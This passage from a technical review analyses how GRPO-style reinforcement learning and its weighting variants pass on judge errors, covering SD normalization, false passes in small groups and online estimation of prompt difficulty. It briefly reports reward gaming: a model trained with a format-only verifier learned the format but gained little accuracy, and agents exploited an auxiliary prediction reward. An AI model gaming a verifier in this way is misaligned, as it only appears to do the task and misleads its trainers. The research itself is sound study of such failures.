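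*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) gives the expected gradient's scale as 1 − 2ε for a verifier that flips each verdict with probability ε, which is J for t = 1 − ε and f = ε. With SD normalization, α equals 1 − 2ε only at p = 0.5 and is smaller on harder or easier prompts.

The attenuation factor compares the judge with a perfect judge under the same normalization, so it can fall even as the average gap between the advantages of correct and incorrect answers grows. With a perfect judge, this gap would be 2 at p = 0.5, 4.6 at p = 0.05 and 10 at p = 0.01. With t = 0.9 and f = 0.1, it is 1.6, 2.3 and 2.6, compared with 0.8 without dividing by the SD. As prompts get harder, the gap levels off at J / √(f(1 − f)), or about 2.7, because false passes keep the observed SD from going to zero.

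According to *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025), GRPO with exact means and SDs maximizes an increasing function of the success rate p. Integrating 1 / √(p(1 − p)) gives this function as 2·arcsin(√p). With an imperfect judge, the function becomes 2·arcsin(√m), so the policy is trained to increase the observed pass rate m. As long as t and f are constant and J is positive, m can rise only if p does.

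As described earlier, f can rise during training, and m then rises with it. This is why Gupta and Joshi remark that GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, including false passes. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* reports an extreme case, in which a small model was trained on grade-school mathematics with a verifier that checked only the format of its answers. The model ended up using the right format 97% of the time, but its accuracy rose only about a third as much as with a correct grader.

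El Mansouri and colleagues also analyze an idealized version of training, in which every step finds the best policy given the penalty for moving away from the reference model. They show that the success rate on each prompt then settles lower with a noisy judge than with a perfect one. For a prompt that the reference model solves 10% of the time, with a penalty weight of 1, their formula gives a success rate of about 0.45 for a perfect judge and 0.36 for a judge with t = 0.9 and f = 0.1.

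This result has little bearing on ordinary training, where the penalty is much weaker. At the weight of 0.01 used in the paper's experiments, the formula puts both values above 0.999. Yet noise lowered accuracy in those experiments. Trained without the SD division, Qwen3-0.6B reached 74.3% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, when the rewards were correct, 69.4% with f = 0.1 and t = 0.8, and 48.4% with f = 0.4 and t = 0.5. These drops are more likely due to slower and noisier learning over a fixed number of steps than to a lower ceiling.

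### Small groups

So far the SD has been a known property of the prompt, but a GRPO trainer estimates it from a handful of verdicts. The difference matters most on prompts that the policy cannot solve. If all G answers are wrong and the judge's errors are independent, the chance of at least one false pass is

1 − (1 − f)^G

In a group of G = 8 wrong answers, the chance that the judge passes at least one is 34% at a false-pass rate of f = 0.05 and 57% at f = 0.1. If only one answer passes, it gets the advantage of +2.65 seen earlier.

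After SD normalization, the squared advantages in any group with mixed verdicts add up to the group size, G. A group of eight answers whose only pass is a judge error therefore carries as much weight as a group with four correct and four incorrect answers, all graded correctly. Without dividing by the SD, the false pass gets an advantage of +0.875 and the other answers get −0.125 each, so the squares add up to 0.875, compared with 2 for the evenly split group.

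A larger group is more likely to contain at least one false pass. At f = 0.01, the chance is 8% with eight answers and 47% with 64. The advantage of a lone pass is √(G − 1), so it also grows with group size, from 2.65 for G = 8 to 7.9 for G = 64. But GRPO averages over the answers in a group, so the false pass contributes less to the average in the larger group, 7.9 / 64 = 0.12 compared with 2.65 / 8 = 0.33.

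Groups at risk of this mistake are common. When Xin recomputed the advantages in the groups of eight described earlier, the most flexible rule-based checker gave all eight answers the same verdict in 65% of the groups. That share would be only 9% if every prompt had a pass rate of 0.26, but it is higher because prompts differ widely in difficulty. Only 26% of all answers passed, so at least 38% of the groups must have been all fails. If all those answers were wrong, a judge with f = 0.05 would give at least one false pass in about a third of those groups.

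That estimate assumes independent errors, but Xin reports a pooled correlation of 0.53 within groups. Suppose the false positive rate averages 0.1 but varies between prompts according to a beta distribution that produces this correlation. The chance of at least one false pass among eight wrong answers then falls from 57% to 23%. The expected number of false passes stays the same, so each affected group contains 3.4 on average instead of 1.4. Fewer prompts would produce misleading updates, but those prompts would do so repeatedly if training returned to them.

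Small groups also limit how far the attenuation factor can fall. Averaging over the possible numbers of passes among an answer's seven companions gives the following results for t = 0.9 and f = 0.1:

| p | α, SD known | α, groups of eight | Groups with mixed verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 99% |
| 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 70% |
| 0.01 | 0.26 | 0.71 | 60% |

The known-SD formula greatly overstates the attenuation on hard prompts because it assumes that a perfect judge would produce advantages larger than any possible in a group of eight. At p = 0.01, the gap between correct and incorrect answers would be 10 with a known SD, but the average gap in a group of eight is about 2.6. A lone correct answer in such a group gets +2.65 whether p is 0.01 or 0.125.

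Dividing by the SD still leaves each prompt's signal share almost unchanged. In groups of eight, the shares are about 0.56, 0.22 and 0.06 with or without the division. They are slightly lower than before because each answer's advantage now also contains the errors in the other answers' grades. The division shifts influence towards hard prompts less than it does when the SD is known, because many of their groups have unanimous grades and drop out. After the division, the noise variances are 0.44, 0.55 and 0.57, compared with 0.36, 0.75 and 0.93 when the SD is known.

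### Continuous scores

Unanimous groups offer this protection only when the judge gives several answers the same reward. A reward model that gives scores such as 3.172 and 3.169 almost never produces a tie. Eight equally good answers still get slightly different scores, and dividing by the SD scales those differences up until their SD is 1. GRPO software usually adds a small constant to the SD to avoid dividing by zero, but a typical value of 0.000001 is too small to prevent this scaling.

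Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, make this argument with the earlier model of a score as true quality q plus noise, whose variance they call τ². After the division, the noise variance is

τ² / (Var(q) + τ²)

When the judge's noise variance τ² is 0.25, noise makes up 0.20 of the normalized variance if the answers differ widely (Var(q) = 1) and 0.96 if they are nearly alike (Var(q) = 0.01). Without dividing by the standard deviation, the noise variance is 0.25 in both cases. As with pass/fail verdicts, dividing doesn't change each prompt's signal share, but it gives the prompt with nearly identical answers as much influence as the informative one.

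Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, a study of language-model agents, turn the same model into a bound on the gradient. With SD normalization, the variance of a gradient estimated from G answers is at least

(1 / G) × (noise variance / reward variance) × (average squared size of the log-probability gradient)

The middle factor is one minus the signal share, so it is 0.36, 0.75 and 0.93 for the three pass/fail prompts. The simplification above treats the last factor as equal across prompts. The paper concludes that prompts with low reward variance get disproportionately noisy updates, which holds when the noise variance is similar across prompts. If a checker makes no errors, the bound is zero however low the reward variance is.

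Wang and colleagues also bound the gradient's signal-to-noise ratio without the division. Their upper bound is √G times the reward's SD divided by the noise's SD. It is loose because the reward's SD includes the noise, so the bound never falls below √G, even for a judge whose verdicts are pure noise. Noise that averages zero for every answer adds nothing to the expected gradient, so we can tighten the bound by replacing the reward's SD with the SD of its signal part. For groups of eight, the tighter bounds are 3.8, 1.6 and 0.75 on the three prompts. At p = 0.01, the noise in a single group's gradient is therefore larger than the expected gradient, with or without the division.

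The same study gives a reason to keep dividing by the standard deviation. It sorted prompts into six buckets by reward variance and measured the gradients. The part of the gradient that came from rewards grew steadily with the variance, while the part from reward-independent penalties stayed about the same. On low-variance prompts, the penalties can therefore outweigh what the policy might learn from the rewards. Rescaling the advantages counteracts this but also amplifies any noise in them.

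In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, Wang (2026) shows that SD normalization can amplify tiny reward differences enough to ruin training. Wang trained agents on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, with a reward of 10 for completing a task and 0 for failing. The agents also earned a much smaller reward for predicting what they would observe next. In groups where every attempt failed, differences in reward came mainly from the predictions, and dividing by the SD cancelled the weight meant to keep them small. With weights of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1, the advantages all reached between 7 and 9, and task success ended at 0% or 1%. Removing only the SD division restored success to the level of runs without the prediction reward.

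A judge with a faint preference for confident wording could have the same effect on a group of equally wrong answers. The comparison is limited, though, because the SD in these experiments covered up to 200 individual steps, which allows larger advantages than a group of eight does. The agents could also learn to exploit the prediction reward, as they could in every such collapse that Wang observed, whereas random judge noise gives the policy nothing consistent to learn.

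### Training with and without the division

Li and colleagues tested their argument by training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. The policy generated eight answers to each prompt, and a reward model, Athene-RM-8B, scored them. They used three versions of the reward: the quality score alone, the score multiplied by a measure of unusual phrasing, and the score multiplied by a measure of how many of the other answers differed in meaning. They trained with each version twice, once with SD division and once without. GPT-4o compared the trained models' answers with reference answers on two benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2.0 (adjusted for length) and the creative-writing part of ArenaHard v2.0.

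| Reward | AlpacaEval win rate, with division | AlpacaEval, without | ArenaHard win rate, with division | ArenaHard, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 48.7% | 52.6% | 61.1% | 68.1% |
| Quality × unusual phrasing | 48.5% | 53.8% | 65.3% | 71.9% |
| Quality × difference in meaning | 51.6% | 55.2% | 69.7% | 68.8% |

Dropping the division by the standard deviation improved five of the six results. The sixth fell by 0.9 points, well within ArenaHard's margin of error of three to four points. The models trained without the division also gave more varied answers in all three comparisons.

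For contrast, Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on competition mathematics with a rule-based checker. Average accuracy on four benchmarks was 23.4% with SD normalization and 23.5% without it. They attribute the difference between the two experiments to noise in the reward model's rewards, which the checker's rewards did not have.

That explanation is plausible, but the experiments do not isolate it. They differ in model, task and penalty weight as well as in the type of reward, and the study did not measure how noisy Athene-RM-8B was. Small differences in score can also be real, and the division would still enlarge them. A policy might do better by ignoring such trivial improvements even if the reward model measured them perfectly. The division also changes the prompts' relative influence even when the checker is perfect.

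El Mansouri and colleagues varied the grader while keeping the model and task the same, which allows a closer comparison. They trained Qwen3-0.6B on GSM8K with groups of five answers and converted the reward models' scores to pass or fail.

| Grader | J | Accuracy with division | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers known | 1 | 78.4% | 74.3% |
| Llama3.1-8B-ORM | 0.46 | 76.5% | 72.6% |
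| AceMath-7B-RM | 0.59 | 72.4% | 70.9% |

If dividing by the SD made judge errors much more harmful, its advantage should shrink or reverse with a noisy grader. The lead narrowed from 4.1 points to 1.5 with AceMath-7B-RM, but hardly changed with the Llama reward model, whose J is lower. Each figure appears to come from a single run, and the test set of 1,319 questions gives each accuracy a standard error of about 1.2 points, so the narrowing could be due to chance. GSM8K is also a weak test of this, because a model that ends up solving about three quarters of the problems probably encounters few with a success rate near zero, where the division shifts the most influence towards noise.

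## Comparing weighting schemes by the judge error they pass on

Dividing by the group's SD and not dividing at all are only two of the options. Other variants of GRPO divide by a different quantity or leave some groups out. With pass/fail rewards, the advantage in each of them is the centred reward times a weight w:

Aᵢ = w · (rᵢ − m̂)

Here m̂ is the share of the group's answers that the judge passed. Every answer in a group gets the same weight w, so these schemes differ only in how much each prompt counts. *DARO* (Zhou, Ma and colleagues, 2025) compares several of them in the same way.

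GRPO's weight is w = 1/√(m̂(1 − m̂)). Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right") sets w = 1. Lite PPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in the whole batch, so w is the same for every prompt in a batch. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Tajwar, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) divides by the group's mean reward, so w = 1/m̂. DAPO (decoupled clip and dynamic sampling policy optimization) keeps GRPO's weight but discards unanimous groups and samples more prompts until the batch is full.

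A weight of w multiplies the noise variance by w². For the judge with t = 0.9 and f = 0.1, the noise variance before weighting is 0.09 on every prompt. In large groups, where m̂ is close to the prompt's pass rate m, the schemes turn it into the following:

| Scheme | Weight w | Noise, p = 0.5 | Noise, p = 0.05 | Noise, p = 0.01 | Ratio, p = 0.01 to p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dr. GRPO | 1 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 1 |
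| Batch-wide SD | 1 / SD of the batch | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 1 |
| GRPO | 1/√(m(1 − m)) | 0.36 | 0.75 | 0.93 | 2.6 |
| DAPO | as GRPO, mixed groups only | 0.36 | 0.75 | 0.93 | 2.6 |
| Mean division | 1/m | 0.36 | 4.6 | 7.7 | 21 |

The batch-wide row assumes equal numbers of the three prompts. The last column is the one to compare, because changing the learning rate can scale a whole row up or down.

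No scheme changes the signal share of a single prompt, but the schemes differ in the signal share of a whole batch. With equal numbers of the three kinds of prompt, the batch's signal share is 0.18 under mean division, compared with 0.32 under GRPO and 0.42 under Dr. GRPO. Under mean division, the hardest prompts supply 54% of the total variance and the medium ones about 6%.

Mean division passes on less judge error than GRPO on easy prompts. At p = 0.99, GRPO's noise variance is again 0.93, while mean division's is 0.11. Mean division would therefore be safer for a judge whose errors are mostly false fails on easy prompts.

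These effects are weaker in small groups. In a group of eight, w = 1/m̂ cannot exceed 8, and many groups from hard prompts are unanimous. Averaged over the possible groups of eight, the ratio falls from 21 to 4.3 for mean division and from 2.6 to 1.3 for GRPO. A single judge error can still have a large effect under mean division. If one answer in eight passes, it gets an advantage of +7 and each of the others gets −1. The squared advantages then total 56, compared with 8 for an evenly split group. Under GRPO, the total is 8 for both groups.

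*ANCORA* (Yang, 2026) uses this same +7 to train a model that writes formally verified programs. A compiler checks the programs, so the lone pass is a real success. Yang chose mean division for its mathematical properties and saw no large or consistent difference from SD division in early, uncontrolled runs.

### Why discarding unanimous groups does not help

DAPO's filter does not protect against judge errors on prompts that the policy cannot solve. With a perfect judge, every answer to such a prompt fails, so the group is unanimous and the filter removes it. With f = 0.1, however, 57% of groups of eight wrong answers contain a false pass, as calculated earlier. Because one false pass is enough to get a prompt through the filter, the filter keeps an unsolvable prompt only when the judge has made a mistake.

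In *MaxRL with Imperfect Reward Signals on Countdown*, a student project for a 2026 Stanford course, Budianu and Bejar checked this on recorded answers to arithmetic puzzles, in groups of 16. When they flipped 10% of the verdicts at random, about 80% of the prompts with no correct answers had at least one answer wrongly marked correct, close to the 81% predicted by 1 − 0.9¹⁶.

The filter does little better on prompts that are barely solvable. At p = 0.01, a perfect judge produces mixed verdicts in 8% of groups of eight, and each of those groups contains a correct answer. The judge with t = 0.9 and f = 0.1 produces mixed verdicts in 60% of groups, and only about 12% of those contain a correct answer that the judge passed.

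Suppose 30% of a training set is unsolvable and the policy solves the rest half the time. Filtering with a perfect judge removes all the unsolvable prompts, but with the noisy judge they still make up 20% of the batch.

DAPO has the same row as GRPO in the table because a unanimous group produces no update in either scheme. DAPO's filter fills the batch with more useful groups but never removes a group that GRPO would have learned from. In Bay and Yearick's simulated training run, where all rewards were correct, DAPO was the fastest of three schemes at raising the success rate on the hardest quarter of prompts. It needed 3.5 times as many samples, and most of the extra ones went to the easiest and hardest prompts. With a noisy judge, the additional samples on the hardest prompts also create more chances for a false pass.

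### What each scheme maximizes

If the judge is perfect and the groups are large, each prompt contributes w(p) times the gradient of its success rate p. Integrating w(p) gives the function of p that the scheme maximizes.

Dr. GRPO in effect maximizes the pass rate p itself, and dividing by a batch-wide SD gives nearly the same objective. GRPO in effect maximizes 2·arcsin(√p), which is the variance-stabilizing transform of a proportion. The pass rate in a group of G answers has variance p(1 − p)/G, which depends on p, but after the transform the variance is about 1/G for any p that is not too close to 0 or 1. GRPO thus equalizes the variance across prompts, but to do so it puts extra weight on the easiest and hardest ones.

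Bay and Yearick measured this effect on Big-Math. In large groups, SD normalization raises the share of the gradient that goes to prompts with success rates below 0.1 or above 0.9 from 13.9% to 24.7%. In their simulation with groups of eight, the share rose only from 14.3% to 17.0%.

Mean division maximizes log p, the log-likelihood of a correct answer. Tajwar and colleagues expand it as

log p = −[(1 − p) + (1 − p)²/2 + (1 − p)³/3 + …]

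where (1 − p)ᵏ is the probability that k attempts all fail. Ordinary reinforcement learning keeps only the first term. Mean division with G answers keeps the first G − 1 terms, so a larger group changes the objective as well as reducing sampling error. With eight answers, the weight on a prompt with p = 0.01 is 6.8, compared with 100 for the full logarithm.

Tajwar and colleagues also prove that the gradient of log p is the average log-probability gradient over only the correct answers, so the policy in effect learns to imitate its own correct answers. They report that mean division beat GRPO in every setting they tested and was up to 20 times more efficient at test-time scaling (solving problems by sampling many answers). Their theory assumes that the verifier is correct.

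If the judge is noisy but t and f are constant, the observed pass rate m = f + J·p replaces p in all these functions. The policy then imitates the answers that passed, about 92% of which are wrong at p = 0.01. But the expected gradient still points in the right direction, as it does under GRPO whenever J is positive.

Judge error also removes much of the emphasis these schemes were meant to place on hard prompts. The table compares the value of raising a prompt's success rate from 0.01 to 0.02 with that of raising it from 0.50 to 0.51.

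| Scheme | Function maximized | Relative value, perfect judge | Relative value, t = 0.9 and f = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dr. GRPO | p | 1 | 1 |
| GRPO | 2·arcsin(√p) | 4.2 | 1.6 |
| Mean division | log p | 35 | 4.5 |

False passes keep m above 0.1, where the functions are much less steep than they are near zero. Mean division therefore gives progress on the hard prompt 4.5 times as much weight, but it also gives that prompt 21 times the noise variance.

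Researchers disagree about whether GRPO gives very hard and very easy prompts too much weight or too little. Dr. GRPO removes the SD division because it gives them too much weight, while *DisCO* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) objects that it gives them too little. Both describe the same update but measure the weight on different quantities. GRPO weights the gradient of p by 1/√(p(1 − p)), which rises as p approaches 0 or 1. That gradient equals p(1 − p) times the contrast between correct and incorrect answers, which is the average log-probability gradient of the correct answers minus that of the incorrect ones. GRPO's weight on the contrast is therefore √(p(1 − p)), which falls as p approaches 0 or 1.

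Li, Lin and colleagues tested a version of GRPO that weights every prompt's contrast equally, which amounts to w = 1/(m̂(1 − m̂)). They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics, with rewards from a rule-based grader. Their version produced a higher share of questions with 100% success and a lower share with 0% than GRPO did. With the noisy judge from the tables, this weight gives a noise ratio of 6.7 at both p = 0.01 and p = 0.99.

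With accurate graders, the choice of scheme often makes little difference to final accuracy. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* compared four variants, including Dr. GRPO and mean division, on grade-school mathematics with a one-billion-parameter model. Average accuracy ranged from 49.7% to 53.7%, while two runs of the same variant differed by up to 1.8 points. Dr. GRPO beat standard GRPO in both of its runs, but by only 0.3 and 1.8 points. Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics with GRPO, Dr. GRPO, DAPO and Lite PPO, and the results were within one point of each other. On Llama-3.1-8B, they ranged from 16.6% for Lite PPO to 20.3% for DAPO.

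### The case for SD normalization as an adaptive step size

*Why GRPO Needs Normalization* defends the SD division with an argument about curvature. In gradient ascent, a long step can overshoot if the gradient changes quickly, so a safe step size is inversely proportional to the curvature. For a simplified policy, the paper proves that the curvature of a prompt's success rate is at most a constant times the variance, p(1 − p). Prompts that the policy almost always fails or almost always solves therefore have low curvature, and longer steps on them are safe. A second bound, which covers a small region around the current parameters, limits the curvature to a constant times the SD, which is why the step is divided by the SD and not by the variance.

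The argument gives a tighter convergence guarantee than the one without normalization when the average SD is below 0.4. A training set made up only of prompts at p = 0.5 would not meet this condition, because each has an SD of 0.5, but a set with a wide spread of difficulty usually does. In experiments on GSM8K and MATH at 1.5 billion parameters, dividing by each prompt's SD beat both no division and dividing by a batch-wide SD, with the largest gains in the middle of training. At seven billion parameters, the three methods were statistically indistinguishable.

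The proof assumes correct rewards and exact gradients. Judge noise does not affect the link between curvature and success rate, but the trainer can use only the SD of the observed rewards, which is a poor guide to the true SD on hard prompts. At p = 0.01, the true SD is 0.10 and the observed SD is 0.31. The step is therefore only 1.6 times as long as at p = 0.5, instead of the five times it would be with a perfect judge. For equal numbers of the three prompts in the first table, this raises the factor in the guarantee from 0.68 to 0.96, which removes almost all of the benefit.

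The assumption of exact gradients is a bigger problem. A longer step also multiplies the errors in the judge's verdicts, and those errors are no smaller where the objective is flat.

The same paper proposes a variant, IS-GRPO, that samples prompts in proportion to their reward SD, and it kept a small lead at seven billion parameters. This sampling could hurt training when the judge is a model. If the judge passes or fails responses to a prompt at random with equal probability, that prompt has the largest possible SD, so the trainer would sample it as often as the most informative prompts.

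### The case for giving hard prompts more weight

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*, argue that GRPO learns too little from rare successes. Only mixed groups, which contain both correct and incorrect answers, produce updates, and on a hard prompt their average pass rate is higher than the true rate. With a true pass rate of p = 0.05 and eight answers per group, the average among mixed groups is 0.149, about three times the true rate. Subtracting this inflated mean understates the advantage of a correct answer.

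The calculation is right, but it doesn't show that the overall update is biased. As Bay and Yearick point out, subtracting the group mean is the same as subtracting the mean of the other seven answers and multiplying by 7/8. The second form is unbiased when we average over all groups, including the unanimous ones, and the learning rate absorbs the 7/8. Yang, Chen and colleagues say that their result concerns only mixed groups. Their method is easier to justify as a deliberate preference for hard prompts.

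History-aware adaptive difficulty weighting (HA-DW) keeps a running estimate C of the policy's pass rate over recent batches. If a prompt's pass rate m̂ is below C, the trainer multiplies the advantages of passing answers by e^|m̂ − C| and those of failing answers by e^(−|m̂ − C|). If m̂ is above C, it swaps the two factors. It also multiplies all advantages by a constant, which was 1.3 or 1.5 in the best runs. Unlike the schemes above, HA-DW weights passing and failing answers in the same group differently.

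HA-DW raised GRPO's average over five mathematics benchmarks from 46.5% to 48.7% for Qwen3-4B-Base and from 49.6% to 52.5% for Qwen3-8B-Base. Over five independent runs of the 4B model, the gain was statistically significant on every benchmark. The gain was 3.4 points on the harder MATH-500 problems, while the two methods performed about the same on the easier ones. This is solid evidence for giving hard prompts extra weight when the rewards are correct.

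HA-DW boosts a false pass as much as a correct one. If C = 0.5 and one answer in eight passes, HA-DW raises that answer's advantage from +2.65 to +3.85 before the constant is applied, and weakens the other answers' advantages from −0.38 to −0.26. The passing answer has a 92% chance of being wrong at p = 0.01 and still a 44% chance at p = 0.125.

Yang, Chen and colleagues tested this weakness by flipping the rewards on a random subset of hard prompts.

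| Method | Correct rewards | Some hard prompts flipped | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 46.5% | 43.5% | 3.0 points |
| GRPO with HA-DW | 48.7% | 44.1% | 4.6 points |

HA-DW's lead shrank from 2.2 points to 0.6. But the flips differ from ordinary judge errors. The description suggests that every verdict on a chosen prompt was flipped. If so, a hard prompt would have looked easy to the trainer, and HA-DW would have treated it as easy. The experiment then provides little evidence about the more common case of a single false pass on a prompt that looks hard.

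In *Harder Is Better* (2026), Dai, Ji and colleagues start from the contrast between passing and failing answers, as Li, Lin and colleagues do. Under GRPO, the average absolute advantage is 1 in an evenly split group of eight and 0.66 in a group with one pass, so the harder question produces a smaller update. The paper's method, difficulty-aware group policy optimization (DGPO), first makes the updates equal in size and then gives harder questions more weight. On a task that combines images and mathematics, DGPO scored 59.95%, compared with 57.43% for GRPO.

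With pass/fail rewards, equalizing the average absolute advantage requires a weight proportional to 1/(m̂(1 − m̂)), which has a noise ratio of 6.7. The extra weight on harder questions comes on top of that. Dai and colleagues aim at questions that are challenging "yet solvable". If the judge makes false passes, treating one pass as proof that a question is solvable will often be a mistake.

Zhou and colleagues learn the prompt weights during training instead of fixing them in advance. They observe that during GRPO training the loss (the quantity the trainer minimizes) is much larger for some pass rates than for others, and argue that the policy then concentrates on one level of difficulty. Their method, difficulty-aware reweighting policy optimization (DARO), sorts prompts by the number of passes and learns one weight for each number by minimizing w·L − ln w, where L is the loss for that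 number of passes. The minimum is at w = 1/L, so every level of difficulty contributes equally to the total.

DARO had the highest average on all three models tested, ahead of GRPO by 1.4 points on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 1.0 on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and 2.7 on Llama-3.1-8B. DARO also uses DAPO's filter, so DAPO is the fairer comparison. DARO leads DAPO by 2.4, 0.5 and 1.1 points, respectively.

Equal contributions are a sensible goal if the policy can learn something from each level of difficulty. With a noisy judge, the prompts with one pass in eight include both hard prompts with a real success and unsolvable prompts with a false one. DARO gives them all the same weight, and its loss contains no information about how many of the passes are false. All three methods rest on the intuition that a rare correct answer is worth more than a common one, which still holds. But they use the judge's passes to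 identify correct answers, and on hard prompts a rare pass is often a mistake.

### Mean division under flipped rewards

In a student project, Budianu and Bejar directly tested mean division with wrong rewards. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B for 50 steps on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target, and flipped each verdict with 10% probability. The model could still find correct answers but produced them much less reliably. The share of problems it solved with a single answer fell from 51.3% to 29.8%, while the share it solved at least once in 32 attempts fell only from 78.0% to 74.0%.

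This evidence is preliminary because each figure comes from a single run and no matching run used SD normalization under noise. To save memory, the students computed each group's advantages from 16 answers but trained on only eight, normally six passes and two fails. On a hard prompt, this keeps every false pass and drops many of the fails that would have offset them, so the results may overstate the damage that mean division does by itself.

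Two smaller analyses support the explanation. When Budianu and Bejar replayed recorded answers with randomly flipped pass/fail verdicts, false passes received 4.5% of the total gradient weight at a flip rate of 1% and 30.8% at a rate of 10%. Early in training, they also reduced the weight of groups with fewer than four passes, which is the opposite of favouring hard prompts. This raised single-answer accuracy under noise from 29.8% to 41.9%.

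A toy experiment compared mean division with undivided rewards on 48 prompts, each with 12 possible answers. Using undivided rewards was equivalent to Dr. GRPO's weighting up to a constant.

| Flip rate | Accuracy, no division | Accuracy, mean division |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 89.1% | 66.5% |
| 10% | 82.7% | 45.5% |
| 20% | 69.6% | 25.3% |

Mean division lost a much larger share of its accuracy, as expected from its noise ratio. It was also well behind with correct rewards, so the toy problem does not reproduce the advantage that Tajwar and colleagues found in language models.

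SD normalization worked better at a similar flip rate in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*. With 10% of verdicts flipped, two GRPO runs achieved 91% and 106% of the improvement that correct rewards produced. With 30% flipped, two runs achieved 61% and 83%, measured on a different set of problems. The paper's explanation for the result at 10%, that normalization exactly cancels the effect of flips on the expected reward, is not quite right, because the attenuation factor described earlier is only 0.8 at p = 0.5 and lower on harder or easier prompts. The optimizer, Adam, does compensate for a uniform reduction in gradient size, which may explain part of the robustness. The model also solved about a fifth of the problems before training, so false passes were probably a smaller share of all passes than they would be on prompts it could almost never solve.

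## Estimating difficulty and discrimination while the policy changes

All the weights above come from the verdicts on a single group of eight answers, which is a small sample. If the policy solves a prompt 25% of the time, the share of passes in a group of eight has a standard error of 0.15, and one group in ten contains no correct answer. Earlier groups for the same prompt provide more information, but they come from an older version of the policy.

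### Pooling pass counts

The usual way to combine old and new groups is with a Beta distribution, which describes uncertainty about the pass rate with two numbers, α and β. They act as running counts of passes and fails, and the estimated pass rate is α / (α + β). Starting from α = β = 1 treats every rate as equally likely. A group of G answers with s passes adds s to α and G − s to β.

Qu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Prompt Difficulty Be Online Predicted for Accelerating RL Finetuning*, add forgetting to this update in a method called model predictive prompt selection (MoPPS):

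α_new = λα + (1 − λ)α₀ + s

β_new = λβ + (1 − λ)β₀ + G − s

Here α₀ and β₀ are the starting values, and λ is the share of the old evidence that survives each update.

Suppose two of the first eight answers pass. The counts become α = 3 and β = 7, for an estimate of 0.30. The next time the prompt comes up, five of eight pass. With λ = 0.5, the counts become α = 1.5 + 0.5 + 5 = 7 and β = 3.5 + 0.5 + 3 = 7, so the estimate is 0.50. With λ = 1, which keeps the old counts in full, they become 8 and 10, and the estimate is 0.44. The pass rate in the second group alone is 0.63.

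Under the Rasch model, an estimated rate p gives a difficulty relative to the policy's ability of b − θ = ln((1 − p) / p). The prompt's estimated difficulty was 0.85 units above the policy's ability after the first group and equal to it after the second.

Raising λ makes the estimate less noisy but slower to follow changes in the policy. With λ = 0.5 and groups of eight, the counts never hold more than the equivalent of 16 answers, so the standard deviation of an estimate near 0.5 stays above 0.11 however long training lasts. With λ = 1, the standard deviation keeps shrinking, but the estimate averages over every past version of the policy. If a prompt's success rate has climbed steadily from 0 to 0.6, the estimate is about 0.3.

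MoPPS draws a random value from each candidate prompt's Beta distribution and trains on the prompts whose draws fall closest to 0.5. Qu and colleagues used groups of eight and started both Beta parameters at 1. They set λ to 0.5 for number puzzles and geometry, and to 1 for mathematics, where they considered the training dynamics relatively stable. The rank correlation between predicted and observed success rates improved during training and settled above 0.5 for all the tasks and models. When they measured difficulty once at the start and never updated it, the correlation declined. On the number puzzles, λ = 0.5 did better than both λ = 1 and λ = 0, which counts only the latest group.

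A rank correlation of 0.5 is useful for choosing prompts. On five mathematics benchmarks, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with MoPPS averaged 51.8%, compared with 48.6% for random selection and 52.0% for DAPO's filter, which needed four times as many answers. But rank correlation does not measure how close the estimates are to the true values. If every estimate were 0.2 too high, the ranking would still be perfect, but a weight that depends on p would be wrong for every prompt.

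The paper also proves a bound on the error, but it is too loose to be useful. If the success rate drifts by at most δ per step, the new error is below λ(old error + δ) + (1 − λ)/2 + η, where η allows for sampling noise. With λ = 0.5, applying this repeatedly gives a bound of 0.5 + δ + 2η, which is no better than always guessing 0.5, since that guess is never wrong by more than 0.5.

Another problem is that MoPPS discounts a prompt's counts only when it selects that prompt, while the policy changes at every step. A prompt that has gone unselected for a hundred steps therefore keeps its old estimate at full confidence. One remedy from IRT is to hold each prompt's difficulty b fixed for a while and let a shared ability θ move. If results on other prompts show that the policy has gained half a unit of ability, the Rasch model raises a neglected prompt's estimated success rate from 0.30 to 0.41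 without any new answers to that prompt. This works only to the extent that a single ability describes the policy's progress, which is often doubtful.

### Errors under a moving policy

*DARE* (Zhou, Jin and colleagues, 2026) measured errors of level directly by training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with GRPO and comparing several difficulty estimates with the failure rate in a fresh group from the current policy. The estimates came from a Beta posterior like that of MoPPS, the prompt's previous group, the similarity of its text to that of other prompts, the policy's uncertainty over its next words, and the policy's own estimate of the prompt's difficulty. All had mean absolute errors above 0.25, or two answers in eight, and the errors began to grow after about 40 steps.

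Part of that error comes from noise in the reference group used to measure it. Two fresh groups from the same policy differed by about 0.17 on average, so even a perfect estimate would have shown some error. If the errors are independent, removing the noise of one reference group leaves an error of about 0.22. That is still large, since it could place a prompt with a true rate of 0.3 at either 0.1 or 0.5. The training set had 35,512 prompts, compared with 7,500 in the MoPPS mathematics runs, which may have made the Beta posterior less accurate, because a larger pool leaves fewer visits per prompt for the same number of steps and batch size.

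DARE's own estimator stores past answers and reweights them. It keeps each answer's verdict r (1 for a pass, 0 for a fail) and the probability the policy gave the answer when it was sampled. The weight w is the answer's probability under the current policy divided by the stored probability, and the estimated success rate is the weighted share of passes, Σwr / Σw. Suppose a prompt has four stored answers, two passes that have become twice as likely and two fails that have become half as likely. The plain pass rate is 0.5 and the reweighted rate is 4/5 = 0.8.

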